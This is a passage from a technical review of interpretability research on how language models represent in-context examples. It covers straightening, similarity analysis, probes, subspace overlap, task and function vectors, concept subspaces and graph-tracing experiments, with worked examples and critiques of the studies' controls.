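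Hosseini and colleagues averaged the angles over a sequence and subtracted the average at a given layer from the average at the first layer. They call the difference straightening. It discards the length of the steps and the path's direction. The idea is that a model could predict the next point on a straight path by continuing the line.

They used the base version of Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. On 600 passages of ordinary narrative text, the path straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and much less when they shuffled the words. They then tested graph tracing, using prompts that were random walks over a hidden grid of 36 words. They placed a new five-word walk either within the first 64 tokens of the prompt or near the end of about 1,000 tokens. With the longer context, the model gave valid next words clearly higher scores than invalid ones, and the path over the new walk was straighter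 and had a lower participation ratio.

The longer context helped about as much whether or not the same five-word walk had appeared earlier in the prompt, so copying is unlikely to explain the result. In a harder version, the walk ran over 16 hidden positions, each of which could produce any of four related words. Hosseini and colleagues withheld some word-to-word transitions from the context and tested the model on them. The model still favoured the valid words, and the path was still straighter than in a short context.

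Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, straightening correlated at 0.87 with the gap in score between valid and invalid words, and at 0.99 with the score of the valid words alone. These correlations are computed from five averages, and almost any two quantities that both rise with context length would correlate strongly.

In few-shot prompts the pattern broke down. Each prompt had eight worked examples and a test question, in a format such as "Q: Latvia" followed by "A: Riga". Hosseini and colleagues measured each part separately, and did the same for riddles with five possible answers, comparing prompts with no examples to prompts with eight:

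| Task | Part of the prompt | Straightening as examples accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and capitals | Question | Falls after the first example, then stays level |
| Countries and capitals | Line break and "A:" | Rises steadily |
| Countries and capitals | Answer | No significant change |
| Riddles | Question | No significant change |
| Riddles | List of choices | Rises |
| Riddles | Answer | Falls |

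Other few-shot tasks, such as counting the colours in a list that also contains animals, gave broadly similar results. Overall, straightening accompanied better prediction in the two grid tasks, but in the few-shot tasks and riddles it appeared mostly in the repeated formatting, with no consistent increase in the answers. In ordinary text, meaningful passages had straighter paths than shuffled ones, but the study did not relate straightness to how well the model predicted each passage.

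Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. The results fit that conclusion but do not establish it. In the few-shot tasks, they analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they could not compare the paths of right and wrong answers. In the grid tasks, the long-context walks also came later in the prompt. Position alone might straighten the path, although the few-shot questions also came later and their paths did not straighten. They studied one family of models and did not alter the paths to see whether predictions changed.

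### Comparing similarities with a hypothesis

Representational similarity analysis starts from a matrix of the similarities between all pairs of items. The researcher computes a second matrix from another system or from a hypothesis, then correlates the entries of the two matrices to get a single number. Because the comparison uses only pairwise similarities, the two systems can have different numbers of coordinates, and the researcher doesn't have to match coordinates between them. According to Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, neuroscientists use the method to compare the patterns that a model predicts with those they measure in the brain.

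The similarity measure determines what the analysis can miss. In the original example, questions A and B are 2 apart both with and without examples, so a matrix of distances is the same in both conditions and does not show the shift of 4 from one condition to the other. Cosine similarity compares directions as seen from the origin, so the shift changes it. It is −1 for the zero-shot activations, (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and 0.88 for the few-shot ones, (4, 1, 0) and (4, −1, 0). The questions seem to have become much more alike, although the examples only moved both of them by the same amount. If each condition is centred separately, the cosine similarity is −1 in both.

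An early application to in-context learning came from Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding In-Context Learning*. They studied two open models, Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B. To get one vector per prompt, they took the largest value of each coordinate over all the prompt's tokens. They standardised the vectors to limit the effect of rogue dimensions, then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors.

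In their first task, Yousefi and colleagues used 256 prompts about 16 straight lines. Each prompt listed between two and eight points on a line and asked for another point's missing coordinate. Two points are enough to determine a line, so they counted any further points as in-context examples. Their hypothesis matrix had a 1 for every pair of prompts whose lines had the same slope and a 0 for every other pair. Both models made smaller errors when the prompts had more points. At four of the five layers examined, all but the first, the similarity matrices also correlated more strongly with the hypothesis matrix, and a classifier trained to predict the slope from the activations improved.

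The second task tested reading comprehension with a distraction. For instance, Patricia might be reading a book and Joseph swimming, while Oliver is doing the same thing as Patricia and is a neighbour of Joseph. The model then had to identify what Oliver is doing. Yousefi and colleagues built three hypothesis matrices. The first predicted similar activations for prompts whose answers were the same activity, and the second for prompts about the same person. The third combined the two, with a value of 0.5 for pairs that matched in only one respect.

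Adding a worked example made both models more accurate. The similarity matrix moved significantly closer to all three hypotheses in Vicuna, and to the activity and combined hypotheses in Llama-2. The change was less widespread than in the first task. For the combined hypothesis, it appeared in Vicuna's middle and deeper layers, but in Llama-2 it was significant in only one of the five layers tested, layer 60. The models also attended more to the informative sentence when given an example, and they answered correctly more often on prompts where they attended to it more.

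This is reasonable evidence that task-relevant similarities grow along with performance, but it does not show that the growing similarities cause the improvement in performance. In the line task, extra points also add information about the slope to the prompt, so the activations could reflect the slope better even if the model did nothing new with that information. The reported significance may also be too strong, because the 4,950 pairs come from only 100 prompts. Each prompt appears in 99 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations.

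Yousefi and colleagues also had no control for prompt length. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) replaced the examples with random text of the same length in 12 open models and measured how far the activations moved from their zero-shot positions. His table shows that random text produced between about 11% and 79% of the movement that real examples did, depending on the model. The abstract gives a range of 40% to 79%, which does not match the table, and random text differs from examples in more than meaning. The figures are rough, but they suggest that a length-matched control would be worthwhile.

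### Projections that use labels

If the researcher already knows which condition each activation belongs to, a supervised method can look for the directions that separate the conditions. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) chooses the direction w that maximises

(scatter between conditions along w) / (scatter within conditions along w).

For two conditions with means m₀ and m₁, the LDA direction is proportional to S_W⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where S_W is the within-condition scatter matrix. With K conditions, there are at most K − 1 LDA directions. In the example with the outlier, the effect of the in-context examples appeared on PCA's second component, which explained under 4% of the variance. LDA would identify this effect because the two conditions differ along that coordinate and activations do not vary along it within either condition.

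LDA discards all variation that does not help to separate the labels, and it can overfit. With 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a linear method can generally find a direction that perfectly separates any two groups of prompts, even if the researcher assigns the labels at random. Clean separation of the prompts used for fitting is therefore not evidence that the direction is real, and the researcher can test this only on prompts held out from the fit.

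A low-rank probe is a linear probe restricted to a small number of directions, r. It returns both a prediction and the r-dimensional subspace used to make it. The chosen rank can overstate how many directions matter. For example, *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes a ten-dimensional map in which two dimensions carry most of the predictive information, and recommends computing the participation ratio of the map's output. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) reports that, in a vision-language model, a subspace of about ten effective dimensions separates the classes in few-shot image classification and is shared across tasks.

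Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, show that such probes can work well but can also easily mislead. They prompted six open models with 20,000 letters produced by a random process with a few hidden states. An ideal observer would track a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the activations with a peak R² (the share of variance explained on held-back tokens) of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers shuffled the belief states, the probes failed almost completely.

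In another, less reassuring control, they gave the models letters drawn independently of one another and computed what an observer who wrongly assumed the hidden process would believe after the last few letters. For three of the four processes they featured, probes recovered these beliefs surprisingly well, even though the letters did not come from the process. This is probably because activations carry information about recent letters, from which a linear map can reconstruct much of the belief state. Sequences from the real process gave a higher R² in most cases, and this difference is better evidence than the high R² itself. Balcells and colleagues warn that linear regression can find structure that is not there, especially when the target has few dimensions, and they support their probe results with interventions on the activations.

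### The overlap of two subspaces

PCA, LDA and low-rank probes all return subspaces, and a researcher may want to know whether two of them are the same. For example, demonstrations might change the subspace in which activations vary. Let P and Q be the matrices that project onto two subspaces of dimension r. Their overlap is

tr(PQ) / r

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. In a room, the floor has the projection matrix diag(1, 1, 0) and one of the walls has diag(1, 0, 1). Their product has a trace of 1, so the overlap is 1/2, reflecting the one direction they share.

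Even two random planes in three dimensions overlap by 2/3 on average. In d dimensions, the average of a random projection matrix Q over all orientations is (r/d) times the identity matrix. The expected trace of PQ is therefore r × r/d, and dividing by r gives a chance overlap of r/d. For two ten-dimensional subspaces in a model with 4,096 coordinates, the chance overlap is only 0.0024.

r/d is too low a baseline. Activations do not fill the whole space evenly, so subspaces fitted to two unrelated sets of prompts will usually overlap far more than that. If the activations for both sets effectively occupied the same 50 dimensions, ten-dimensional subspaces chosen at random within them would overlap by 0.2 on average. A more useful comparison is the overlap between two random halves of the data from one condition, which shows how high the overlap can get when the condition stays the same.

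Like separate PCA fits, the overlap misses a pure shift between conditions. It also ignores how much the activations vary along each direction.

### Nonlinear maps

t-SNE and UMAP draw high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Both take in a set of activations, or the distances between them, and return two coordinates per point. The axes have no meaning of their own and there is no explained variance to report.

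t-SNE first gives every pair of points a weight that shrinks rapidly with distance. Seen from one point, a neighbour at distance D gets a weight proportional to exp(−D²/2σ²), where the method sets σ separately for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points around on the plane until the weights computed there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and arranges the points so that linked ones attract and others repel each other.

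The first step mostly loses the distances between groups. With σ = 1, a point at distance 1 has a weight of about 0.6. At distance 10 it is about 2 × 10⁻²², and at distance 100 it is smaller still. Both are effectively zero, so t-SNE can barely distinguish a group 10 away from one 100 away. UMAP has the same problem if no links join the groups. The gap between two clusters on the plane then depends largely on the starting positions and on how the points repel each other. Cluster sizes are equally unreliable, because adjusting σ evens out differences in density.

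Both methods can also split a continuous spread of points into separate clumps, especially when the number of neighbours is small. A sensible precaution is to vary that number and the random seed, and to check any grouping against distances in the original space.

Yousefi and colleagues include a t-SNE map of Llama-2's activations for simple sentences such as "Patricia is reading a book." Most of the clusters contain sentences about a single activity, but one contains sentences about a person, Ileana. Their similarity matrix, computed before any projection, also shows that sentences that share an activity or a name have similar activations, which makes the grouping credible. The map is not evidence that two activities with neighbouring clusters have more similar activations than two at opposite edges.

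## How examples encode the task in activations

Two prompts can end the same way but require different answers. *From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of prompts that end in "c →", where the answer is "d" after "a → b" and "b → c" but "C" after "a → A" and "b → B". The model predicts the answer from its activation at the last arrow, so the examples must move that activation to a different place for each task. In the middle layers, activations for the same task are close together even when the examples differ, and a single vector from that region can often replace the examples.

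### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model compresses the set S of examples in a prompt into one vector θ(S), then computes its answer from only θ(S) and the query. If so, inserting θ(S) into a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task.

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) applies their definition to small tasks in which two items joined by "@" precede an equals sign. One task is to copy the first item. The procedure has four steps:

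1. Write 100 prompts for the task, each with 60 examples followed by a query.
2. At each layer, record the activation at the final "=" and average it over the prompts.
3. Run the model on a query without examples, and replace the activation at its "=" with the average from the same layer. Repeat this for 100 queries and record the accuracy.
4. Keep the layer with the best accuracy. The average from that layer is the task vector.

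The average comes from other prompts, so it does not contain the answer to the new query. The new query remains in the activations at its own positions, and attention heads in later layers can read it from there. The choice of layer matters because the last token's activation in an early layer does not yet contain enough information from the examples, while after a very late layer, too few layers remain to apply the task to the query.

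*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets two conditions for saying that a task vector has formed. Accuracy with the vector must be higher than zero-shot accuracy, and it must come close to the model's accuracy with real examples. A vector that raises accuracy from 5% to 20% when real examples give 90% meets only the first condition, because it reproduces only a small part of the examples' effect.

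### Function vectors and in-context vectors

A task vector is a whole activation. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the components that write the task into that activation. They used causal mediation analysis, here a form of activation patching that moves the output of one attention head at a time from an informative prompt to an uninformative one. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. A function vector combines the average outputs of these heads, and researchers add it to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there.

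Todd and colleagues found that function vectors also work in ordinary text unlike the lists of examples they came from, with the strongest effects in the middle layers. The vectors often contain information about the possible outputs, such as that the answer to a translation task is a French word, but this information alone was not enough to reconstruct a working vector. Adding two function vectors sometimes produced a vector that worked to some extent for a combined task.

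In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced in-context vectors, which steer a model by shifting its activations along a principal direction of the differences between paired activations. Centring those differences before PCA would remove the average shift between pairs.

Later work suggests that one vector at one position does not hold the whole task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors are more effective when they combine activations from several layers and several arrow tokens. It also conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples before it. Such a combination would keep what the examples share and weaken what is specific to any one of them.

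Another problem is that researchers have no agreed definition of a task vector. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, point out that researchers have taken task vectors from hidden states, attention heads and MLPs, and have justified their choices mainly by whether inserting the vector works. Yan et al. say this has sometimes led to contradictory results. Even with one definition, the effect of inserting a vector depends on the layer, as *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) notes. A failed insertion at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has no task vector.

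### Compression, then expansion

To follow the task through the layers, Jiang and colleagues compare how far activations for one task spread with how far apart the tasks are. At a given layer, let m_t be the mean last-token activation for task t, and var_t the average squared distance of that task's activations from m_t. Their measure, task-distance normalized variance, is

TDNV = Σ_t Σ_{t′≠t} (var_t + var_t′) / (2‖m_t − m_t′‖²).

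A low value means that prompts for the same task have similar activations and prompts for different tasks do not. Suppose two tasks each have a variance of 1 and their means are 2 apart. Each ordering of the pair contributes (1 + 1)/(2 × 4) = 0.25, so the total is 0.5. With five tasks at the same spacing, there are 20 ordered pairs and the total is 5, so values are comparable only between analyses that use the same number of tasks.

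Jiang and colleagues used two groups of five tasks. Tasks in the first group mapped one letter to another, such as the next letter or its upper-case form. Tasks in the second mapped a list to one of its properties, such as its first element or its length. They ran 100 prompts per task, each with 15 examples, mostly on a 7-billion-parameter version of Deepseek-coder. TDNV fell through the early layers, reached a minimum in the middle and then rose. The same U shape appeared in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J. It also appeared in Mamba, which is not a transformer and has no attention, so the pattern does not depend on attention.

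The accuracy of task vectors rose as TDNV fell and peaked at about the layer where TDNV was lowest. Early-exit accuracy, which measures how often the model's final readout can extract the correct answer from an intermediate activation, stayed low until that layer and then rose quickly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the early layers compress the examples into a representation of the task, and the later layers expand that representation to incorporate the query and produce the answer. The TDNV minimum can also be used to choose a layer for a task vector without patching.

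The match with task-vector accuracy supports the compression half of this account well, but the expansion half is less certain. In the letter tasks, Jiang and colleagues kept the query fixed and varied only the examples, so differences between queries can't explain why the activations spread out again. The late rise in TDNV might also come from the means moving closer together, because TDNV is a ratio and either part could have changed.

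The U shape develops during training. In checkpoints of Amber, a model with 6.7 billion weights, TDNV was flat across layers before training and curved more sharply as training progressed. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, the larger ones had more compact task representations in the middle layers and higher accuracy, both when given examples and when given a task vector.

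More examples also made the representations more compact. Jiang and colleagues explain this by separating the error in the task representation into bias and variance, and argue that attention reduces both as examples accumulate. In a simple case, where each example gives the right position for the task plus an independent error and the model averages K examples equally, the variance of the average is 1/K of the variance from one example. Going from 1 to 4 examples removes 75% of the original variance, and going from 4 to 10 removes only another 15% of the original.

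Wrong examples made the representations less compact and lowered accuracy, although the tasks remained distinguishable up to a certain amount of noise. Later correct examples could suppress the effect of an early error, while errors near the end of the prompt did more damage. Order would make no difference if the model simply averaged the examples, so it seems to give later ones more weight.

### Examples compared with instructions

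A prompt can also specify the task with an instruction and no examples. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, found that the two kinds of prompt affect activations differently even when they give similar accuracy. They had a separate language model write sentences with labels for sentiment, topic and intent, with five categories for each, and asked base models, which had no training in following instructions, to classify the sentences.

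Their main measure is manifold capacity, which is roughly the number of classes per dimension that a linear readout could separate. They computed it for the average activation over the tokens of the sentence to be classified, which shows how the model represents that sentence. They also computed it for the activation at the last token of the prompt, which shows what information is available for the answer.

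Examples made the sentiment categories more separable in the sentence averages from the early to middle layers, while an instruction hardly did. Surprisingly, the effect was about the same whether the examples had correct labels, arbitrary letters, or labels that consistently swapped one emotion for another. At this stage, the model seems to respond more to the kind of sentence in the examples than to the mapping they demonstrate. However, the baseline was the bare sentence in the same format, a much shorter prompt. Ovcharov found that random text of equal length produces part of the movement, so the examples' content may not explain all of the change.

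The instruction and the examples both made the categories more separable at the last token, and the examples did so more. Yet the instruction gave better accuracy than prompts with five examples or fewer. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the activations and the model's readout, in which the categories are well separated but not along the directions that the model converts into the correct words.

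Their best evidence comes from prompts with the same number of examples. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples they drew, while capacity in the final layer barely changed. Even the worst prompts had higher capacity than the instruction. The same mismatch appeared with swapped labels, where the categories stayed as separable as with correct labels but the model could not learn to answer "Anger" for joyful sentences. Few-shot activations can therefore look well separated in a plot even when the model's answers are very poor.

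Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), however, found no consistent evidence in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* that relevant instructions improve a text's representation. They placed texts in 26 templates, including five with strings of random words and one with no added text, and trained linear probes to classify the texts from the resulting activations. The tasks were toxicity, sentiment, topic and whether one sentence follows from another. They compared probes after relevant instructions, such as a question about sentiment for a sentiment probe, with probes after irrelevant questions or random strings. On the toxicity data and on film reviews, probes on BERT's activations generally did better with any template, including random words, while probes on GPT-2's activations consistently did worse.

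These results mostly agree with *The Geometry of Prompting* where the two studies overlap, although they appear to contradict it. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy tested no prompts with examples, and their main results use averages over tokens, where Kirsanov and colleagues also found little effect from instructions. The results are probably also weak because BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are small and had relatively little training data. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy acknowledge that their findings may not extend to larger models that respond better to prompts.

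One control averaged separate embeddings of the instruction and the text, so a given instruction shifted every text's vector by the same amount. Probe scores for BERT's last layer stayed between 60.47 and 60.49 for every instruction, as expected, because a linear probe can compensate for a constant shift. The shift could still change the output of a model with a fixed readout, which is how function vectors work.

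Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how much of an instruction's effect is such a shift. They gave models the same stories or images under two prompts, for example "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the last-token activations. They then fitted five increasingly flexible maps from the activations under the first prompt to those under the second:

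| Map | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Translation | Add the same vector to every activation |
| Rigid map with uniform scaling | Also rotate, reflect and resize the whole set |
| Rigid map with axis-wise scaling | Also stretch each aligned axis separately |
| Affine map | Also mix coordinates in any linear way |
| Nonlinear map | Also bend the set, using a small neural network |

Each map was scored on stories or images held out from the fit. The share of the change that map k explains is (RSS₀ − RSS_k)/RSS₀, where RSS₀ is the summed squared difference between the two sets of activations and RSS_k is what remains after applying the map. Translation explained the largest share across three language models and three vision-language models. The more flexible maps added smaller amounts, mainly in the middle and late layers.

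Translation cannot change how the stories are arranged relative to each other, so stories that group by topic under the first prompt would stay grouped by topic. Under the second prompt, the late-layer activations grouped by emotion, and the affine map was the least flexible map that came close to reproducing this. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte inserted the mapped activations into runs with the first prompt, translation alone moved the answers substantially towards those for the second prompt, and each more flexible map brought them closer.

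A change that accounts for little of the variance can therefore substantially affect the answers. This may also explain why adding a single vector can work well but still fall short of a real prompt. But Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested only instructions, so their results don't show whether in-context examples produce the same mixture of shift and rearrangement.

### Familiar and novel tasks

Examples may lead a model to recognise a task from its training or to work out a new one. Yan and colleagues argue that these two processes use different parts of activation space. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences with a hidden task, so they knew which tasks the models had seen. In one experiment, the task was a biased die and the sequence listed its rolls. In the others, the task was a linear regression or a Markov chain, a process in which the next token depends only on the current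 one.

They define the task vector θ_k as the average activation for task k minus the average over all tasks, in the limit of a long sequence. For a shorter sequence, they propose that the activation at position t is approximately

h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_{t,k} θ_k + ν(s_t)

where μ_t is the overall mean, ν(s_t) depends on the current token s_t, and the weights β are non-negative and add up to one. The weights should match the probability of each task given the sequence so far. Suppose that training included two equally common dice, and that die A shows a six half the time and die B a tenth of the time. After one six, the probability of die A is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6, so the activation should lie five sixths of the way from B's task vector to A's. After a second six, the probability is 25/26 and the activation should be almost at A's vector.

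In models trained on three tasks, this fit most layers and positions well, and the fitted weights closely followed the true probabilities. The fit was worse in the last layers for regression and Markov chains, where the effects of task and token no longer simply added. Yan and colleagues also set these weights to random values and checked whether the model predicted the corresponding mixture of tasks. For dice, the divergence between the model's predictions and that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

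A model cannot handle every new task by mixing the vectors of known tasks. Mixtures of three task vectors lie in a plane, while the probabilities of a six-sided die have five free values. A model that predicts accurately for any die must therefore use directions outside the plane. Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, but their proof does not determine where the additional directions should lie.

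Models were trained on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare ones. With few rare tasks, the models treated a new task as a mixture of familiar ones. With many, they instead used statistics of the current sequence, such as how often each number had appeared, and activations for new tasks lay almost at right angles to the plane of the common task vectors. Further tests linked this change to the amount of data per rare task, since it disappeared when that amount was held constant.

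Near-orthogonality is common in high dimensions, so Yan and colleagues also removed subspaces from the activations and measured how much predictions worsened. They removed either the task-vector subspace or a second subspace orthogonal to it, which they had chosen because removing it hurt predictions on rare tasks. The table gives the damage as a percentage of the improvement the model had gained from context. A value above 100% means that predictions became worse than with no useful context.

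| Experiment | Task-vector subspace removed: common tasks | Task-vector subspace removed: new tasks | Second subspace removed: common tasks | Second subspace removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Removing random directions had an effect of 3% or less. This is strong evidence that the small models handle familiar and new tasks in separate subspaces, at least in their middle layers.

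For pretrained language models, the evidence is only observational. Yan and colleagues gave 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights familiar word tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French, and altered versions of those tasks with an unnatural change to the input or the answer. With more examples, activations for the familiar tasks approached the corresponding task vector, while activations for the altered tasks stayed nearly orthogonal to the task-vector subspace. Gemma-3-4B was an exception. An activation that contained no information about the altered task would also be nearly orthogonal, so near-orthogonality alone doesn't show that the models had learned the altered task in a different subspace.

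In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received statements by one of three personas. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This resembles the gradual updating in the small models, although there were no true probabilities to compare the weights with.

Task vectors of this kind do not always exist. Yan and colleagues trained another small transformer on sequences with a hidden string of balanced brackets, where the next bracket can depend on one that opened long before. Even with the hidden string and the last few brackets fixed, the activation varied greatly at some positions, because the model was encoding the whole sequence of brackets so far. Averaging such activations would discard information the model needs to continue the sequence.

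### Concept subspaces

The tasks that a model recognises may vary along many directions at once, in which case a single vector per task does not describe the whole family. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, start from a linear model in which each task is a vector w of d numbers, and the answer to an input x is y = w · x. They assume that all tasks in the family have the form

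w = Uβ

where U is a matrix with d rows and r columns, its columns have length one and are at right angles to one another, and r is much smaller than d. The r numbers in β identify the task. The answer can then be rewritten as y = β · (Uᵀx), so only r coordinates of the input matter.

For example, let d = 3 and r = 2, and let the columns of U be the first two axes. If β = (2, −1), then w = (2, −1, 0), and the input (3, 1, 7) gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The 7 has no effect because its weight is 0. A learner that knew U would need to estimate only the two entries of β from the examples.

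A learner that does not know U may still give some weight to the third coordinate, because in a short list of examples it can rise and fall with one of the others by chance. Tang and colleagues study ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, and show that its prediction splits exactly into two parts. One is a regression on the r relevant coordinates, and the other is leakage from the irrelevant ones. With M noise-free examples, and if the relevant and irrelevant coordinates are independent, the error in estimating β is at most a constant times

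√(r + log(a₀/δ)) / M

with probability at least 1 − δ, where a₀ is a fixed number. The bound depends on r and not on d. The leakage also shrinks with more examples, but more slowly, and it grows with the spread of the irrelevant coordinates.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves anything about a language model, but it motivates a test. If a transformer does something similar, a small subspace of its activations should contain most of what the examples contribute. They tested this on Llama-3-8B with 34 factual relations from the CounterFact dataset, such as the relation between a country and its capital. Each prompt had 12 examples. A clean prompt used correct examples of one relation, and a corrupted prompt disrupted the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers, while keeping the format and length the same. Matching the length is an advantage over comparing with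 zero-shot prompts, which are shorter.

They first copied the whole last-token activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, one layer at a time. This had almost no effect up to layer 14, some effect from layer 15 and a steep increase in effect after layer 21. They chose layer 30 and estimated the subspace there:

1. Collect the last-token activations from n clean prompts as the rows of a matrix H.
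2. For each prompt, take the vector that the model's readout uses to score the first token of the correct answer. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix Y.
3. Compute the cross-covariance, C = HᵀY/n, and its singular value decomposition.
4. Keep the smallest number of leading directions on the activation side that account for 98% of the squared singular values.

Unlike PCA, this method ranks directions by how strongly they vary together with the answers. It selected 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. If P is the projection onto the subspace, the patched activation is

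h_patched = h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted).

This changes the activation within the subspace and leaves the rest as it was. Replacing P with I − P patches only the complement, the 4,023 dimensions outside the subspace. The accuracies were:

| Run | Dimensions patched | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Complement patched | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
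| Concept subspace patched | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Whole activation patched | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Clean prompt | 0 | 66.0% | 100% |

Several controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary small subspace would work as well. In one, Tang and colleagues tried to switch the model from one relation to another by inserting activations from the second. This succeeded in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, and 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task, compared with 2.5% with no intervention. In another, they added noise of about twice the activation's length. Accuracy on questions that the model had answered correctly fell to just over 20% when the noise was inside the learned subspace, and to around two thirds when it was outside.

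The result also held in Qwen2.5-7B, where patching 45 of 3,584 dimensions restored 83.7% of the gap and patching the complement lowered accuracy below the baseline. The effect was weaker in a translation task where only the examples indicated whether to answer in French or Spanish. Patching 92 dimensions of Llama-3-8B's activation restored 40.5% of the gap in this task, compared with 72.0% for the whole activation and 1.0% for the complement.

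Tang and colleagues also measured how the position in the subspace changes with the number of examples. For each query, they subtracted the zero-shot coordinates from the few-shot ones and repeated this with 50 different sets of examples. The resulting points moved closer together as examples were added, more so between one and four examples than between four and ten. Averaging over examples would produce this pattern.

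The complement can affect accuracy more than the 0% suggests. Tang and colleagues inserted parts of the change that examples cause in activations into runs without examples. When they inserted only the part inside the subspace, accuracy rose from 51% for one example to about 66% for four or more. With only the part outside, it rose from 39% for one example to 58% for twelve. The full few-shot model's accuracy rose from 55% to 75%. They therefore describe the subspace as a dominant but incomplete carrier of the task, and stress that the results do not imply that the full circuit behind in-context learning is low-dimensional. They also acknowledge that patching a subspace can steer a model without identifying the directions the model normally uses.

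The subspace may contain the answer as well as the task. Tang and colleagues fitted it to the readout vectors of correct answers at layer 30 of 32, where the answer is probably already present. The patched activation also came from a clean run on the same query. If the query is "France", patching could restore "Paris" by copying the answer instead of the relation "capital of". Switching between relations has the same weakness, because the inserted activation came from a run on the same subject under the other relation.

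The size of the subspace also suggests that it holds much more than the identity of the relation. The average activations of 34 relations span at most 34 dimensions, but the subspace has about 70. Some of the excess could be noise, but with more data the estimate fell only to 61 or 62. A useful test would be to take the patch from a prompt about a different country, as in the procedure for task vectors. If the model still answered "Paris" for France, the subspace would have to carry the relation.

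## How words in a prompt come to mirror a hidden graph

Countries and their capitals probably appear together many times in a language model's training data, so examples of them in a prompt may only need to indicate a relation the model already represents. In graph tracing, the relations between the words exist only in the prompt, so the model can't rely on one it learned in training. With enough context, a model predicts valid next words, and its average activations for the words take on the layout of the hidden graph. Several groups have reproduced both results, but they disagree about how the layout forms.

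### The graph-tracing task

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4 by 4 grid without regard to their meanings. They simulated a random walk, which starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour above, below, left or right. The prompt lists the words visited but doesn't mention the grid, so the model (Llama-3.1-8B in the main experiments) could infer the grid only from the order of the words.

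Any neighbour of the current word is a valid next word, so Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the neighbours. If the neighbours of "car" are "apple" and "bird", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy at that step is 0.8. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would give about 0.19, because a word on this grid has three neighbours on average. Arditi (2026) repeated the experiment in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post in the ICLR 2026 blog track, and found an accuracy of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

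Park and colleagues applied PCA to one class mean per word, taken over the latest 50 tokens. A single walk might not visit all 16 words in that window, so they used 16 prompts, each starting from a different word. At layer 26 of 32, a grid appeared in the first two components as the prompt grew longer, with neighbouring words close together.

The same happened with a ring and with a hexagonal lattice. For the ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk. Ordinary word meanings still influenced the earlier layers. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, although they were far apart on the ring. By about layer 26, they were on nearly opposite sides of the plot. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the ring appeared in the second and third components instead of the first two.

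In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found similar layouts in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in OLMo-2-13B, but the models made little use of these representations when a later task required them. The graphs were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For some combinations of model and graph, the layout formed early and then degraded as the prompt continued.

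They also repeated the experiment with many random placements of the words, in case one placement happened to match the words' meanings. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise uses a new assignment of words in each of 200 trials when measuring accuracy on grids of 9 and 16 words.

### Weekdays in a new order

The days of the week already have a strong order, and language models tend to represent them as a circle. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a ring in a scrambled order, then gave a model a prompt listing random pairs of neighbours from that ring. At first, the model's predictions followed the ordinary week. As the prompt listed more pairs, the predictions quickly stopped following that order, then shifted more slowly to the new one.

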